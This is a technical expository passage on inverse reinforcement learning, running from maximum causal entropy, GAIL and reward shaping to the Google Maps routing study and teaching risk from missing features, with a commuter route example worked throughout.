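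Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend the older formula. They prove that it gives the distribution over paths that matches the expert's features while staying as close as possible, in Kullback–Leibler divergence, to the distribution that the transition probabilities alone would produce. This justification is cleaner than the original, but it lets the model change the odds of random outcomes. In the formula's distribution, the crossing is open on 99.995% of the mornings when the driver goes there. If we require the odds to stay as they are, the transition probabilities cancel out of the divergence and leave minus the causal entropy. Minimising the divergence then gives the 2010 method.

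Snoswell and colleagues also found that the published 2008 algorithm only approximates its own model when outcomes are random. The algorithm chooses actions as if the odds of each outcome had changed, then counts visits to each state using the true odds. Their exact algorithm learned rewards better in their experiments.

### Deriving the recursion

The learner has to maximise causal entropy while matching the expert's feature expectations. As in 2008, the multipliers θ serve as the reward weights, with r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a). For fixed weights, the policy must maximise

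E[Σ_t γᵗ (r(s_t, a_t) − log π(a_t|s_t))],

which is the expected reward plus a bonus for unpredictable actions.

Gleave and Toyer solve this by differentiating the whole expression, but it is easier to work backwards from the last decision. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s. At the last step, this is just r(s, a). The learner chooses probabilities that sum to 1 and maximise

Σ_a π(a|s) (Q(s, a) − log π(a|s)).

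With a multiplier η for the requirement that they sum to 1, setting the derivative to zero gives

Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) − 1 + η = 0.

So Q(s, a) − log π(a|s) is the same number for every action. Call it V(s). Rearranging gives π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)), and since the probabilities sum to 1, V(s) must equal log Σ_a exp Q(s, a). The quantity being maximised is an average of Q − log π over the actions, so its highest value is also V(s). That makes V(s) the value of reaching state s. One step earlier, an action earns its own reward and leads to some next state s′, and the same argument applies again. The complete recursion is

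Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s)).

The middle line is a soft maximum, which is close to the largest Q when one action is much better than the rest. Replacing it with an ordinary maximum gives value iteration, a standard method for finding an optimal policy.

For the driver, Q is 0 for the certain road and 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × (−5) = 0 for the crossing. Then V = log 2 = 0.69, and the driver takes each road with probability exp(0 − 0.69) = 50%. If a closed crossing had a reward of −500, Q for the crossing would be −247.5 and the driver would almost never choose it.

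Without discounting, the 2008 and 2010 backward passes differ only in what they average over the possible next states. With Z = exp V, the 2008 pass averages Z and the 2010 pass averages log Z. (A version that Ziebart and colleagues published in 2009 puts the average in the exponent, as the 2010 pass does, but averages Z rather than log Z.) If each action has only one possible outcome, the two passes agree, so the results for the four routes and the taxi data still hold. If an action has several possible outcomes, the 2008 formula can overvalue it but never undervalue it, because the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms.

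Fitting the weights works as before, with the new recursion as the backward pass. The problem remains convex even with random outcomes, so the search can't get stuck at a worse solution.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had already derived this recursion from a different model. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey of both fields, traces it to a model that John Rust published in 1987. In Rust's model, each action carries an extra reward ε(a) that the person can see but the researcher can't, and the person picks the action with the highest total rather than randomising. If these hidden rewards are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, the researcher sees exactly the choice probabilities above. The entropy bonus is the average hidden reward of the chosen action.

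In Rust's model, missing features can be part of ε only if the hidden rewards average zero for every action and are independent from one decision to the next. The school on route 3 violates both conditions because it puts the driver off every morning. The survey calls independence over time a restrictive assumption, made for computational reasons. When the reward is linear, the economists' models also start from a list of "known functions", which IRL researchers call features.

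### A guarantee about prediction

Ziebart and colleagues also proved in 2010 that the worst-case guarantee about prediction loss holds when outcomes are random. The forecaster now predicts each action from only the past and present. An opponent may choose any driver policy that has the stated feature expectations in the known environment. Predicting with the maximum causal entropy policy gives the smallest possible worst-case average loss.

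Predicting a 50% chance that the driver takes the level crossing gives a loss of 0.69 per morning, however often the driver takes it. The 2008 formula predicts 98.7%, which gives a loss of 4.32 per morning if the driver always takes the certain road.

The guarantee depends on which features are chosen as constraints, because nothing else limits the opponent. On the four routes, adding the school to the list reduces the best guaranteed loss from 1.39 per trip to 1.02. The theorem is true with either list, so a designer cannot use it to tell that the shorter one is incomplete. It also does not bound how much reward the learner loses because of a missing feature, and it assumes that the transition probabilities and the expert's exact feature expectations are known.

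Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks. For the first, they added noise to the actions of an optimal helicopter controller and recorded five attempts to hover, each 100 time steps long. Maximum margin planning did poorly because no cost function made the noisy flights optimal. A controller planned with the causal-entropy weights did at least as well as the demonstrations on the original cost function, and often better.

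A pursuit game tested random outcomes more directly. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid, and their attempted moves succeeded with a probability between 0.2 and 1, depending on the agent. Each agent liked or disliked sharing a square with each of the others. Across six versions of the game, the causal model consistently predicted moves better than a model that treated chance as the 2008 method did. In the third task, a simulated mechanic tested and repaired a car that would not start, trading off the owner's cost, the mechanic's profit and the time taken. The causal model predicted the mechanic's choices better than a model based on past frequencies, even with a tenth of the training data.

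These experiments are good evidence that the method handles random outcomes and imperfect experts. But in each one, the demonstrator's behaviour came from a reward based on the same features the learner received, so none tested the method with an incomplete list of features.

### Mean-field games and forbidden tiles in 2026

Researchers still combine this principle with features fixed in advance. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) applies it to crowds so large that no individual has a noticeable effect on the whole. Each person responds to the distribution of the others, as commuters do when travel time depends on how many people use a road. The learner looks for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the expert's features and keep the crowd's distribution steady.

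The paper uses the long-run average reward instead of a discounted total, which makes the recursion harder to solve. With discounting, each backward pass shrinks the remaining error by a factor of γ. Alkır and colleagues get a similar effect by subtracting a shared component from the transition probabilities, so the remainder sums to less than 1. In simulations of consumer choice and of malware spreading through a network, the learned policies closely matched the expert's.

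The method assumes that the designer knows the feature map, the transition probabilities, and the expert population's long-run distribution and exact feature expectations. It also assumes that every policy settles into a stable long-run pattern. One version allows infinitely many features by using a kernel, a function that measures how similar two situations are, but the designer still has to choose the kernel.

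*Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) uses the maximum causal entropy principle as a baseline for learning one reward from several demonstrators of unequal skill. The baseline multiplies each demonstrator's Q values by a number representing how reliably that demonstrator picks the better action. These numbers are fixed before the learner fits the reward.

Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, try to learn what experts avoid as well as what they like. They simulated two kinds of walker on a grid, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. Neither could enter water. The algorithm received 20 unlabelled paths, ten from each kind. It repeatedly sorted the paths into groups, fitted weights for each group, and marked tiles as forbidden to everyone. Each move on this grid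 has only one possible outcome, so the 2008 path distribution they use is the same as the causal version. They gave the algorithm the four terrain features and the transition probabilities.

A forbidden tile acts like an extra feature that applies only to that tile and has a weight of minus infinity, so the algorithm can add features to the designer's list. It correctly marked water tiles as forbidden, but also several ordinary tiles that neither kind of walker had visited. Comparing likelihoods can't separate the two cases, because forbidding any unvisited tile removes competing paths and so never makes the observed paths less probable. Only a threshold on the improvement in likelihood stops the algorithm from forbidding more tiles. If the driver had skipped route 3 on all 20 mornings, the algorithm could likewise mark the street outside the school as closed to traffic.

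## From 2010: building features from simpler ones, then learning the reward with neural networks

The features a designer lists apply in any town, unlike a forbidden tile, but the classic methods can only add up each feature's separate contribution to the reward. By 2010, an algorithm could use the demonstrations to find useful combinations of these features.

### A tree of yes-or-no questions

Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010), in *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked the designer for a large collection of component features, which are simple properties such as being in the right lane or near a police car. Their algorithm, FIRL, works out which of these matter and in which combinations. It starts with no features of its own and repeats two steps:

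1. Find a reward that makes the demonstrated actions optimal. Many rewards do, so choose the one closest to what the current features can express.
2. Fit a regression tree to that reward. Each branch of the tree asks a yes-or-no question about one component feature, and all the states that reach the same leaf get the same reward. Each leaf becomes a new feature, equal to 1 for the states that reach it and 0 for the rest.

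Each leaf of the tree is a logical conjunction of simpler features, such as "in the right lane and not near a police car". In the first step, the reward differs from what the current features can express only where that is needed to match the demonstrations. The next tree adds combinations of features that capture those differences. According to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), the method searches for a minimal tree whose features keep the reward consistent with the demonstrated behaviour.

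FIRL assumes that the expert is optimal, so to apply it to the four routes we have to drop the two odd trips and keep the 18 on routes 1 and 2. Those two routes must now earn the same reward, and more than routes 3 and 4. No weights on the main road and the bridge can achieve this, which is why maximum margin planning failed on these trips. A tree that asks about the main road and then about the bridge has four leaves, one per route, and can give them rewards of 1, 1, 0 and 0. (The first question achieves nothing by itself, since the routes with the main road and those without it both average 0.5. A tree-building program that wanted an improvement from every question would stop before it began.)

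One of the leaves is "main road and bridge", which picks out the school route, so in this town the new feature works as well as the missing one. Levine and colleagues point out that the learned reward can be transferred to any new environment where the component features are well defined. The main road and the bridge are well defined in a town whose school is somewhere else, but there the learner would avoid a harmless street and drive past the school, because no series of questions about the two listed properties can show whether a street has a school.

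Levine and colleagues compared FIRL with the methods of 2004 and 2006 on a simulated highway, with many irrelevant features among the useful ones. Their "lawful" expert drove fast but not in the right lane, and their "outlaw" expert drove fast except near police cars. They also tested MMPBoost, which extends maximum margin planning by training classifiers to tell the teacher's path from the planner's and using them as new features. The table gives the results for the lawful expert.

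| Method | Actions mispredicted | Distance between feature expectations | Average speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 0% | 0 | 2.410 |
| FIRL | 22.9% | 0.025 | 2.314 |
| MMPBoost, started from one speed feature | 24.1% | 0.088 | 2.410 |
| MMPBoost | 27.2% | 0.113 | 1.068 |
| Maximum margin planning | 27.0% | 0.111 | 1.068 |
| Abbeel and Ng | 38.6% | 0.202 | 1.054 |
| Random | 42.7% | 0.220 | 1.053 |

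The linear methods drove at close to the lowest speed, and the 2004 method was barely better than random. Levine and colleagues think the irrelevant features overwhelmed MMPBoost, which cannot exclude any. When they started it from a single speed feature they knew to be relevant, it matched the expert's average speed exactly and mispredicted only slightly more actions than FIRL. But the videos show it speeding in the right lane, which the lawful expert avoided. Results for the outlaw expert were similar.

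The experiment shows that FIRL can select the relevant component features from a list that also contains irrelevant ones. It did not test how FIRL performs when relevant features are missing, because the list included everything the two experts cared about.

### Smooth rewards and readable rules

FIRL needs yes-or-no features as well as an optimal expert. In 2011 Levine, Popović and Koltun, in *Nonlinear Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Gaussian Processes*, did without both. A Gaussian process estimates a function at a new point from its values at similar points. Here the similarity of two states with feature values x and x′ is

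k(x, x′) = β exp(−½ Σ_i λ_i (x_i − x′_i)²),

where β is an overall scale and λ_i is the relevance of feature i. The algorithm learns the relevances together with the rewards at a chosen set of states. It looks for values that make the demonstrations probable under the maximum-entropy model without making the reward needlessly complicated. When λ_i falls to zero, feature i stops affecting the reward.

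They tested it on "objectworld", which later researchers have reused. Objects are scattered over a 32 by 32 grid, and each has an inner and an outer colour. The reward is positive in cells that are both within three cells of one outer colour and within two cells of another, negative near the first colour alone, and zero elsewhere. The learner's features are the distances to the nearest object of each colour, and most colours have no effect on the reward. With 16 or more example paths of eight steps each, the new method learned rewards that were as good for planning as the true one. The linear maximum-entropy method could not represent the rule, and FIRL also did worse than the new method, probably because the demonstrations contained mistakes.

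The method has to invert a matrix with one row for each chosen state, and the computation this takes grows with the cube of the number of chosen states. The search can also stop at a local optimum, so the researchers restarted it from several random points. In the formula, two streets with the same feature values (x = x′) have the highest possible similarity and get the same reward. This is true of any reward computed from the listed features, so more computing power does not remove the limit.

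Two years later, Choi and Kim's *Bayesian Nonparametric Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* returned to logical conjunctions but allowed for an expert who makes mistakes. In their method, each component feature can appear in a combination, appear negated, or be absent, so M component features allow up to 3^M combinations, which is more than 600 trillion for the 31 in their highway test. Their prior covers all of these combinations without fixing in advance how many are used, and they sampled from the posterior by repeatedly adding, dropping and negating component features.

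On objectworld, Choi and Kim's most probable reward used four combinations, while FIRL built 21. FIRL needs more because every state belongs to exactly one leaf, whereas Choi and Kim's combinations can overlap and their weights add up. Two of the four combinations were exactly the two conditions in the true reward. The other two included an irrelevant third colour. As a result, states that should all have had the same negative reward got about −19 near the third colour and −11 away from it. Anyone reading the four combinations can spot this error, which would be much harder to find in a Gaussian process. When the expert moved at random a fifth of the time, Choi and Kim's method beat both FIRL and the Gaussian process.

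They also applied it to 500 taxi trips in San Francisco, with component features for road type, speed limit, number of lanes, one-way streets and the angle of each turn. They assumed that a domain expert has supplied every property that might influence the reward, and called this "a small assumption". It looks large for taxis, because the drivers in Pittsburgh rated accidents and construction as the strongest influences on their routes, and neither is on the San Francisco list.

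### Passing the gap in visits back through a network

A neural network's intermediate layers act as features that the network learns, so nobody has to choose them by hand. *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner, 2015) showed that the 2008 maximum-entropy method needs only a small change to train a neural network as the reward function.

The likelihood of the demonstrations depends on the network's weights θ only through the reward r(s) that the network gives to each state. If we treat each state as having its own feature, the 2008 gradient tells us how the likelihood responds to one state's reward:

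∂L/∂r(s) = μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)],

where μ_D(s) is how often the expert visits the state on an average trip and E[μ(s)] is how often the learner is expected to. By the chain rule, the gradient for the network's weights is

∂L/∂θ = Σ_s (μ_D(s) − E[μ(s)]) × ∂r(s)/∂θ.

The first factor comes from the same backward and forward passes over the road network as before. The second comes from backpropagation, which computes how each weight affects the neural network's output. In each round of training, the learner computes the rewards, plans, counts the visits, and passes the difference in visits back through the neural network. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, ∂r(s)/∂θ_k is just φ_k(s), and the formula reduces to the difference in feature counts that Ziebart and colleagues used.

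The learner starts with 25% on each of the four routes, while the driver's shares are 45%, 45%, 5% and 5%, so the gaps are +20, +20, −20 and −20 percentage points. In the linear model, the change in each feature's weight depends on the sum of the gaps on the routes that have that feature. That sum is zero for both the main road (routes 1 and 3) and the bridge (routes 2 and 3), so the weights never change, although every route has the wrong probability. If the network has a hidden unit that is active only on a route with both the main road and the bridge, that unit's weight falls, because its only gap is the −20 from route 3. The weights on the main road and the bridge can then rise, and training can continue until the learner's shares match the driver's. The hidden unit substitutes for the school, as FIRL's feature did, and the network would make the same mistake in the next town.

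Wulfmeier and colleagues tested a network with two hidden layers on demonstrations in which 30% of the actions were random. It performed about as well as the best earlier methods on existing benchmarks and better on a new one whose reward varied sharply from place to place. Unlike the Gaussian process, the trained network takes the same time to compute a reward regardless of how many demonstrations it learned from. But the likelihood no longer has a single peak, so gradient ascent can get stuck.

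If the map is a regular grid, their networks can also compute a state's reward from the patch of map around it, so the designer no longer has to calculate distances to objects in advance. *Watch This* (2016) used sensor measurements as the network's input to learn costs for planning paths through urban environments. This relaxes the known-features assumption. A network can learn that drivers avoid the streets beside schools without anyone having listed "passes a school" as a feature, but only if the map marks school buildings. The designer still has to choose the network's inputs, but that is easier than listing the features.

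A network can also learn the features while the reward stays linear. Lee, Srinivasan and Doshi-Velez (2019), in *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features*, wanted to infer what clinicians were aiming for when they treated sepsis in intensive care, where a learner cannot try out its own policies. They trained a network to predict both the expert's next action and the patient's next state, used its shared hidden layers as the features, and ran the 2004 max-margin algorithm on them. A second network estimated each policy's feature expectations from the recorded data. On three standard control problems, their method came close to the expert with about a tenth of the data needed by two other methods that learn from recorded data. The 2004 guarantee depends on whether the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the hidden-layer features, and predicting actions well doesn't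 ensure this.

### Matching every state and action

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, asked what happens if the learner matches everything the expert does and not just a few averages. They worked with the occupancy measure,

ρ_π(s, a) = π(a|s) Σ_t γᵗ P(s_t = s | π),

which gives the discounted visit counts from Syed and colleagues' linear program. Only one policy produces any given set of them.

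Ho and Ermon fitted the earlier methods into a single problem. The learner chooses a policy π, and an opponent chooses a cost c (a reward with its sign reversed) from an allowed set C:

minimise over π: −H(π) + max over c in C of (E_π[c] − E_πE[c]).

H is the causal entropy, and π_E is the expert's policy. If C contains all weighted sums of the features with a weight vector of length at most 1, the maximum is the straight-line distance between the learner's and the expert's feature expectations, as in Abbeel and Ng's method. If the weights must instead be non-negative and sum to 1, the maximum is the largest excess cost on any one feature, as in Syed and Schapire's game. If C contains every possible cost, the learner has to match the expert's occupancy measure exactly.

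This explains why a poor list of features leads to poor imitation. An apprenticeship algorithm in effect encodes the expert's behaviour as one of the costs in C, then tries to recover a policy from that cost. If no cost in C explains the behaviour, the encoding loses information needed to recover the policy, such as the driver's avoidance of the school.

Allowing every cost is impractical, though. A finite set of recordings contains no examples of most state-action pairs, and exact matching would forbid all of them. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) therefore trains a neural network as a classifier, D, which estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the expert. As *Multi-Agent Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2018) writes it, the classifier maximises

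E_πE[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))],

and the learner is trying to make this small while keeping its entropy high. In effect the learner gets a reward for behaviour that the classifier mistakes for the expert's. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) restates the aim as minimising the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two occupancy measures, a distance that is 0 when they are identical and log 2, or about 0.69, when they don't overlap at all.

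In the four-route example, the maximum-entropy learner with two features and the projection method's mixture of routes 3 and 4 both match the driver's feature expectations exactly. Their Jensen–Shannon divergences from the driver are still 0.10 and 0.53, so GAIL would keep improving both. If a learner takes each route 25% of the time, the best possible classifier gives a trip on route 1 or 2 a 64% probability of being the driver's (0.45 ÷ 0.70), and a trip on route 3 or 4 a 17% probability (0.05 ÷ 0.30). The learner therefore shifts towards routes 1 and 2.

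When the learner's routes fully match the driver's, the best classifier gives every route a 50% chance of being the driver's. Osa and colleagues note that GAIL does not recover the reward function and so isn't fully a form of IRL. GAIL can keep the learner away from the school in this town by copying the driver's choice of streets, but an engineer who wants to plan for a different town has only a classifier that rates every route equally. In simulated physics tasks with many dimensions, GAIL imitated experts much better than the methods Ho and Ermon compared it with.

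### Rewards that behaviour cannot tell apart

A flexible reward also brings back much of the ambiguity that Ng and Russell had found in 2000. We can see exactly how much by solving the maximum causal entropy recursion, as Gleave and Toyer give it, for the reward:

r(s, a) = log π(a|s) + V(s) − γE[V(s′)].

Even if we had unlimited demonstrations and knew the expert's policy π exactly, we could choose any value of V for each state, and the formula would return a reward that produces exactly this policy. So the policy determines the reward only up to one free number per state. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's result gives a way to determine these numbers from demonstrations under two discount factors.

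Changing V is equivalent to adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each step's reward, for some function Φ of the state. Along a path these additions cancel in pairs, leaving only −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every policy. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that this potential-based shaping never changes which policy is optimal, and that no other addition guarantees this in every environment.

In the network version of the four routes, we can add 5 to the reward for taking the main road and subtract 5 from the reward for each of the two streets that leave the junction at its end. This doesn't change any route's total reward or the driver's predicted behaviour at any junction. But if the city then extends the main road straight to the driver's workplace, bypassing that junction, the model predicts that the driver will take the extended road on 99% of trips, compared with 47% under the original rewards.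 The prediction rises because the extended road avoids the streets whose lower rewards cancelled the extra 5.

The weighted sum of the listed features rules this alteration out. One of the two streets leaving the junction has none of the features, so its reward is 0 under any weights and cannot be −5. A reward with a separate number for every street allows the alteration. Removing the designer's short list therefore adds flexibility but also removes the restriction that had made the weights informative.

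Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine tried to separate the two in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018). Their classifier resembles GAIL's, but they built it from g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), so that h can absorb the shaping and leave g as a reward that works elsewhere. They proved that g equals the true reward, up to a constant, if the true reward depends only on the state, each action has one possible outcome, and any two states are joined by a chain in which each neighbouring pair can follow the same earlier state. The small network in the example fails the last condition because the streets after the main road and those after the back road never follow the same street. The added 5 could therefore still end up in g.

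### More data and less readable rewards

Flexible rewards also need more demonstration data. Abbeel and Ng learned 15 weights from two minutes of driving, but a network with thousands of weights can fit a few demonstrations in many ways. In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that leading maximum-entropy methods learned rewards that overfit the demonstrations and gave little useful guidance in states the demonstrations didn't cover. An engineer most needs a reward in those states, because there is no record of what the expert would do there.

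Adversarial training has its own difficulties. It alternates between improving the reward and improving the policy, and Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2025), in *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, describe this as computationally expensive and hard to stabilise. They went back to matching features, and searched for the policy directly without an opponent. (Successor features are feature expectations calculated from a given state and action.)

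A person can check whether the weight on collisions in a linear reward has the right sign, but a neural network's individual weights have no such meaning. *Learning Transparent Reward Models via Unsupervised Feature Selection* (2024) criticises adversarial methods for producing rewards that are hard to understand and amend, and instead selects a small set of state features automatically. In *Automated Feature Selection for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Baimukashev, Alcan and Kyrki (2024) start from the measured state variables and generate powers and products of them as candidate features. Matching the averages of these candidates means matching the statistical moments of the expert's behaviour. For example, a learner that matches the average speed and the average squared speed also matches how much the speed varies. Their algorithm keeps the candidates most closely related to how probable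 a trajectory is. The resulting reward is again a weighted sum that a person can inspect, but it is limited to the variables that somebody chose to measure.

### A reward for every street in Google Maps

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, presented at ICLR in 2024, lets readers compare a more flexible function with additional features on real roads. The researchers modelled the world's road network with about 200 million states and trained on 110 million routes. For each stretch of road, they had a travel time predicted from past traffic, along with properties such as distance, surface condition, speed limit, road type and changes of name.

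Their planning method is a compromise between the classic ones. It considers all possible paths for a fixed number of steps, as maximum entropy does, and then assumes that the traveller takes the best route from there. With zero steps it becomes maximum margin planning without the margin, and with one step it becomes Bayesian IRL. Using ten steps gave the most accurate routes, and training was 70% faster than with maximum entropy.

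Worldwide, the final model exactly reproduced 49.6% of car journeys, against 42.8% for travel time with hand-tuned penalties. The researchers report this as a relative gain of 15.9%. For mopeds and other two-wheelers, which they could test only in a smaller set of cities, the gain was 24.1%. In those cities they also tried four kinds of reward with the same planning method:

| Reward | Parameters | Car journeys matched | Two-wheeler journeys matched |
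|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum of the listed features | 3,900 | 45.5% | 49.4% |
| Neural network on the listed features | 144,000 | 46.3% | 50.0% |
| A separate number for each road segment | 360 million | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| Network plus separate numbers | about 360 million | 50.3% | 55.6% |

(The weighted sum has thousands of parameters because each region has its own weights.)

For cars, replacing the weighted sum with a network gained less than one percentage point, while giving each road segment its own reward gained almost four. So most of the improvement came from information about particular roads that the network could not derive from the listed features. In Nottingham, for instance, the map data wrongly marked a road as private because it had a gate, although the gate was never closed. The model learned a large positive reward for that segment, which cancelled the error. A network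 given only the road's private status could not distinguish this gate from a locked one.

Separate rewards for each segment are hard to reuse, like the individual street features in Ziebart and colleagues' second taxi study. They also gave poor probability estimates when used alone. The average negative log probability of the recorded car journeys (lower is better) was 26.7 with separate rewards alone, 3.9 with the weighted sum, and 2.9 with the network and separate rewards together.

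It's also not clear whose preferences the model learned. The trips came from people navigating with Google Maps, many of whom were presumably following its suggestions, so some of the match between the model and the drivers may reflect the earlier routing system. The researchers warn that the model will have learned some rewards that don't reflect what users want. When they tested models trained in one of five regions on another, accuracy fell by as much as 9.1 percentage points. They attribute this to local preferences, but a missing feature that varies between cities could have the same effect.

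### Distance instead of a weighted sum in 2026

In October 2026, researchers were still looking for rewards that are more flexible than a weighted sum but smaller than a network. Rusu, Praturu and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperbolic Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, keep the designer's features and fit them with the maximum-entropy method. They change only the formula for the reward, which now depends on how far the state's features φ are from a learned point θ:

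R(s) = −½d², where d = arcosh(θ₀φ₀ − θ·φ), θ₀ = √(1 + ‖θ‖²) and φ₀ = √(1 + ‖φ‖²).

This is a distance in hyperbolic space, a curved space where the volume around a point grows exponentially with the radius. Rusu and colleagues suggest that the extra room keeps the rewards around neighbouring objects from blurring together. There is still only one parameter per feature, but each feature's effect now depends on the values of the others.

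On objectworld with 50 objects, the hyperbolic rewards led to better policies than a linear reward or a neural network, including on new grids. The most strongly curved version did best as the number of examples grew. Rusu and colleagues also modelled visitors walking around a ceramics gallery at the Los Angeles County Museum of Art. The 15 features were the visitor's distance from each of the 13 exhibits and position in the room. After training on 18 recorded walks, the most strongly curved version predicted visitors' paths better than all the other models, and it used 15 parameters while the neural network used 1,601. The final test used only four walks, so the ranking could easily change with more data.

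The fitted reward also contained interactions between pairs of exhibits. These were stronger for pairs that the same visitors tended to approach, even after the researchers allowed for the distance between the exhibits. The network can also represent such interactions, but its fitted reward showed none, perhaps because 18 walks were too few to learn them.

The formula is still too restrictive for the commuter. Routes 1 and 2 should both be closer to θ than routes 3 and 4 are. The distance rises with θ₀φ₀ − θ·φ, so if they were, the sum of this quantity over routes 1 and 2 would be smaller than the sum over routes 3 and 4. Each pair uses the main road once and the bridge once, so the θ·φ terms cancel when we subtract the second sum from the first. The difference is θ₀(√2 + √2 − √3 − √1), or about 0.096θ₀, which is always positive. Routes 1 and 2 therefore can't both be closer, whatever the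 values of θ, and the same argument works for any other curvature. FIRL's tree and a small network can both represent this driver with the same two features.

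## 2018: How much is lost when a feature is missing

A learner that lacks the school feature can match the driver perfectly on the features it has and still earn less true reward. Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018) worked out how much less in *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*.

### What the learner cannot see

The 2018 paper keeps the linear reward of 2004, R(s) = w·φ(s), and scales the true weights w to length 1. The expert, called the teacher, knows all the features φ(s). The learner receives Aφ(s) instead, where A is a fixed matrix called the learner's worldview. In the simplest case, A keeps some features and drops the others. It can also rescale features or add them together, like a road sensor that counts cars and lorries as one total.

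Multiplying by A erases some differences between policies. The kernel of A is the set of vectors that A maps to zero. For the commuter, A keeps the main road and the bridge and drops the school, so the kernel contains every vector of the form (0, 0, x). If two policies' feature expectations differ only by such a vector, the learner cannot distinguish the policies, whatever reward it considers.

The teaching risk measures how much of the true reward depends on these invisible differences:

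ρ = the largest value of w·v, over all v in the kernel with length at most 1.

This is the length of the projection of w onto the kernel. It is 0 when the learner's features can express the true reward exactly, and 1 when they can't express any of it.

Suppose the learner matches the expert exactly in its own view. The difference d between their true feature expectations then lies in the kernel, so the definition of ρ limits the difference in true reward:

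|w·d| ≤ ρ × ‖d‖.

### The risk for the four routes

The three weights fitted to the driver's trips were 2.20, 2.20 and −4.39, a ratio of 1 : 1 : −2. Scaling them to length 1 gives (1, 1, −2)/√6. The projection onto the kernel keeps only the last entry, so ρ = 2/√6, or about 0.82.

The maximum-entropy learner passes the school on 25% of trips, while the driver passes it on 5%. They agree on the other two features, so ‖d‖ = 0.20 and the bound on the loss is 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.163. Multiplying by 5.38, the length of the original weight vector, gives 0.88 in the original units, which is exactly what this learner lost.

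The bound is exact because only one feature is missing, so the kernel is a line and d has to point along it. With several missing features, d might point in a direction the driver doesn't care about, and the loss would be smaller than the bound.

Unfortunately, ‖d‖ depends on how often the learner passes the school, which the learner can't measure. Theorem 1 replaces it with the diameter of the set of achievable feature expectations, which is the largest distance between any two policies. The theorem also allows for an imperfect match. If the learner is within ε of the expert in its own view, then

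difference in true reward < ε/σ(A) + ρ × diameter,

where σ(A) is the smallest factor by which A multiplies the length of any vector at right angles to the kernel.

The proof splits d into a part inside the kernel and a part at right angles to it. The second part appears shorter than ε to the learner, so its true length is less than ε/σ(A). The first part is no longer than the diameter, and each unit of it changes the reward by at most ρ. Neu and Szepesvári's objection about units also applies to this bound, because σ(A) depends on how the features are scaled. If the designer codes the bridge as 0.1 instead of 1, σ(A) is 0.1, and an apparent mismatch of 0.05 can correspond to a true mismatch of 0.5.

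For the commuter, routes 3 and 4 are the furthest apart, at a distance of √3 ≈ 1.73. Theorem 1 therefore allows a loss of 0.82 × 1.73 = 1.41 even with a perfect match. In the same units, the best route earns only 0.41 more than the worst, so the guarantee rules out no route. The 2004 bound on the leftover reward can also be too loose to rule anything out.

### Five cells in a row

A learner that lacks a feature can also learn bad behavior from a good demonstration. Haug and colleagues give an example with five cells in a row, whose rewards from left to right are −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. The agent starts in a random cell and must move left or right at every step. The learner's only feature equals 1 in the central cell and 0 elsewhere.

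The optimal policy goes right as fast as possible and then alternates between the last two cells. Its mirror image goes left and alternates between the first two. The two policies visit the central cell equally often, and no other deterministic policy matches that frequency. A learner that matches the optimal demonstration may therefore learn the worst possible behaviour.

The teacher could instead go to the central cell and alternate between it and the cell on its right. The learner may again pick the mirror image, but that policy loses less reward than before. The table gives the average discounted rewards for γ = 0.9.

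| Demonstration | Learner copies it | Learner picks the mirror image |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 6.20 | −6.20 |
| Stay near the centre | 2.09 | −2.09 |

The second demonstration is safer but no better on average. If the learner is equally likely to pick either policy, its expected reward is zero whichever demonstration it sees. The teaching risk here is 1, because the only cell the learner can recognise has no reward.

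### When the optimal policy looks like a mistake

The learner in the five-cell example will also struggle to explain the optimal policy. If the central cell had a positive reward, the expert should keep returning to it. If the reward were negative, an expert who started on the left should stay there instead of crossing the centre.

Proposition 1 generalises this. If the teaching risk is above zero, a policy that is optimal under the true reward is suboptimal under every reward the learner can build from its features, except the one with all-zero weights. In that case, a method that assumes an optimal expert cannot find a nonzero reward that fits the assumption.

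The proof assumes that the achievable feature expectations fill a solid region with a smooth boundary. Each boundary point is therefore optimal for only one direction of weights, which at the expert's point is the direction of w. Every reward the learner can express is at right angles to the kernel, but w is not at right angles to it when the risk is above zero.

Haug and colleagues call this a technical assumption, but it matters. Their model has finitely many states and actions, so its achievable feature expectations form a polytope, and a corner of a polytope is optimal for a range of weights. Route 1 is such a corner. It is one of the driver's two best routes, and weights of 1 for the main road and −1 for the bridge also make it the best. A driver who always took route 1 would therefore look optimal to the learner, despite a teaching risk of 0.82, while one who alternated between routes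 1 and 2 would not. So the feature list may be incomplete even when an expert looks optimal.

Theorem 2 limits how bad the optimal policy can look. For some unit weights on the learner's features, it falls short of the apparent best by at most

diameter × ‖A‖ × ρ/√(1 − ρ²),

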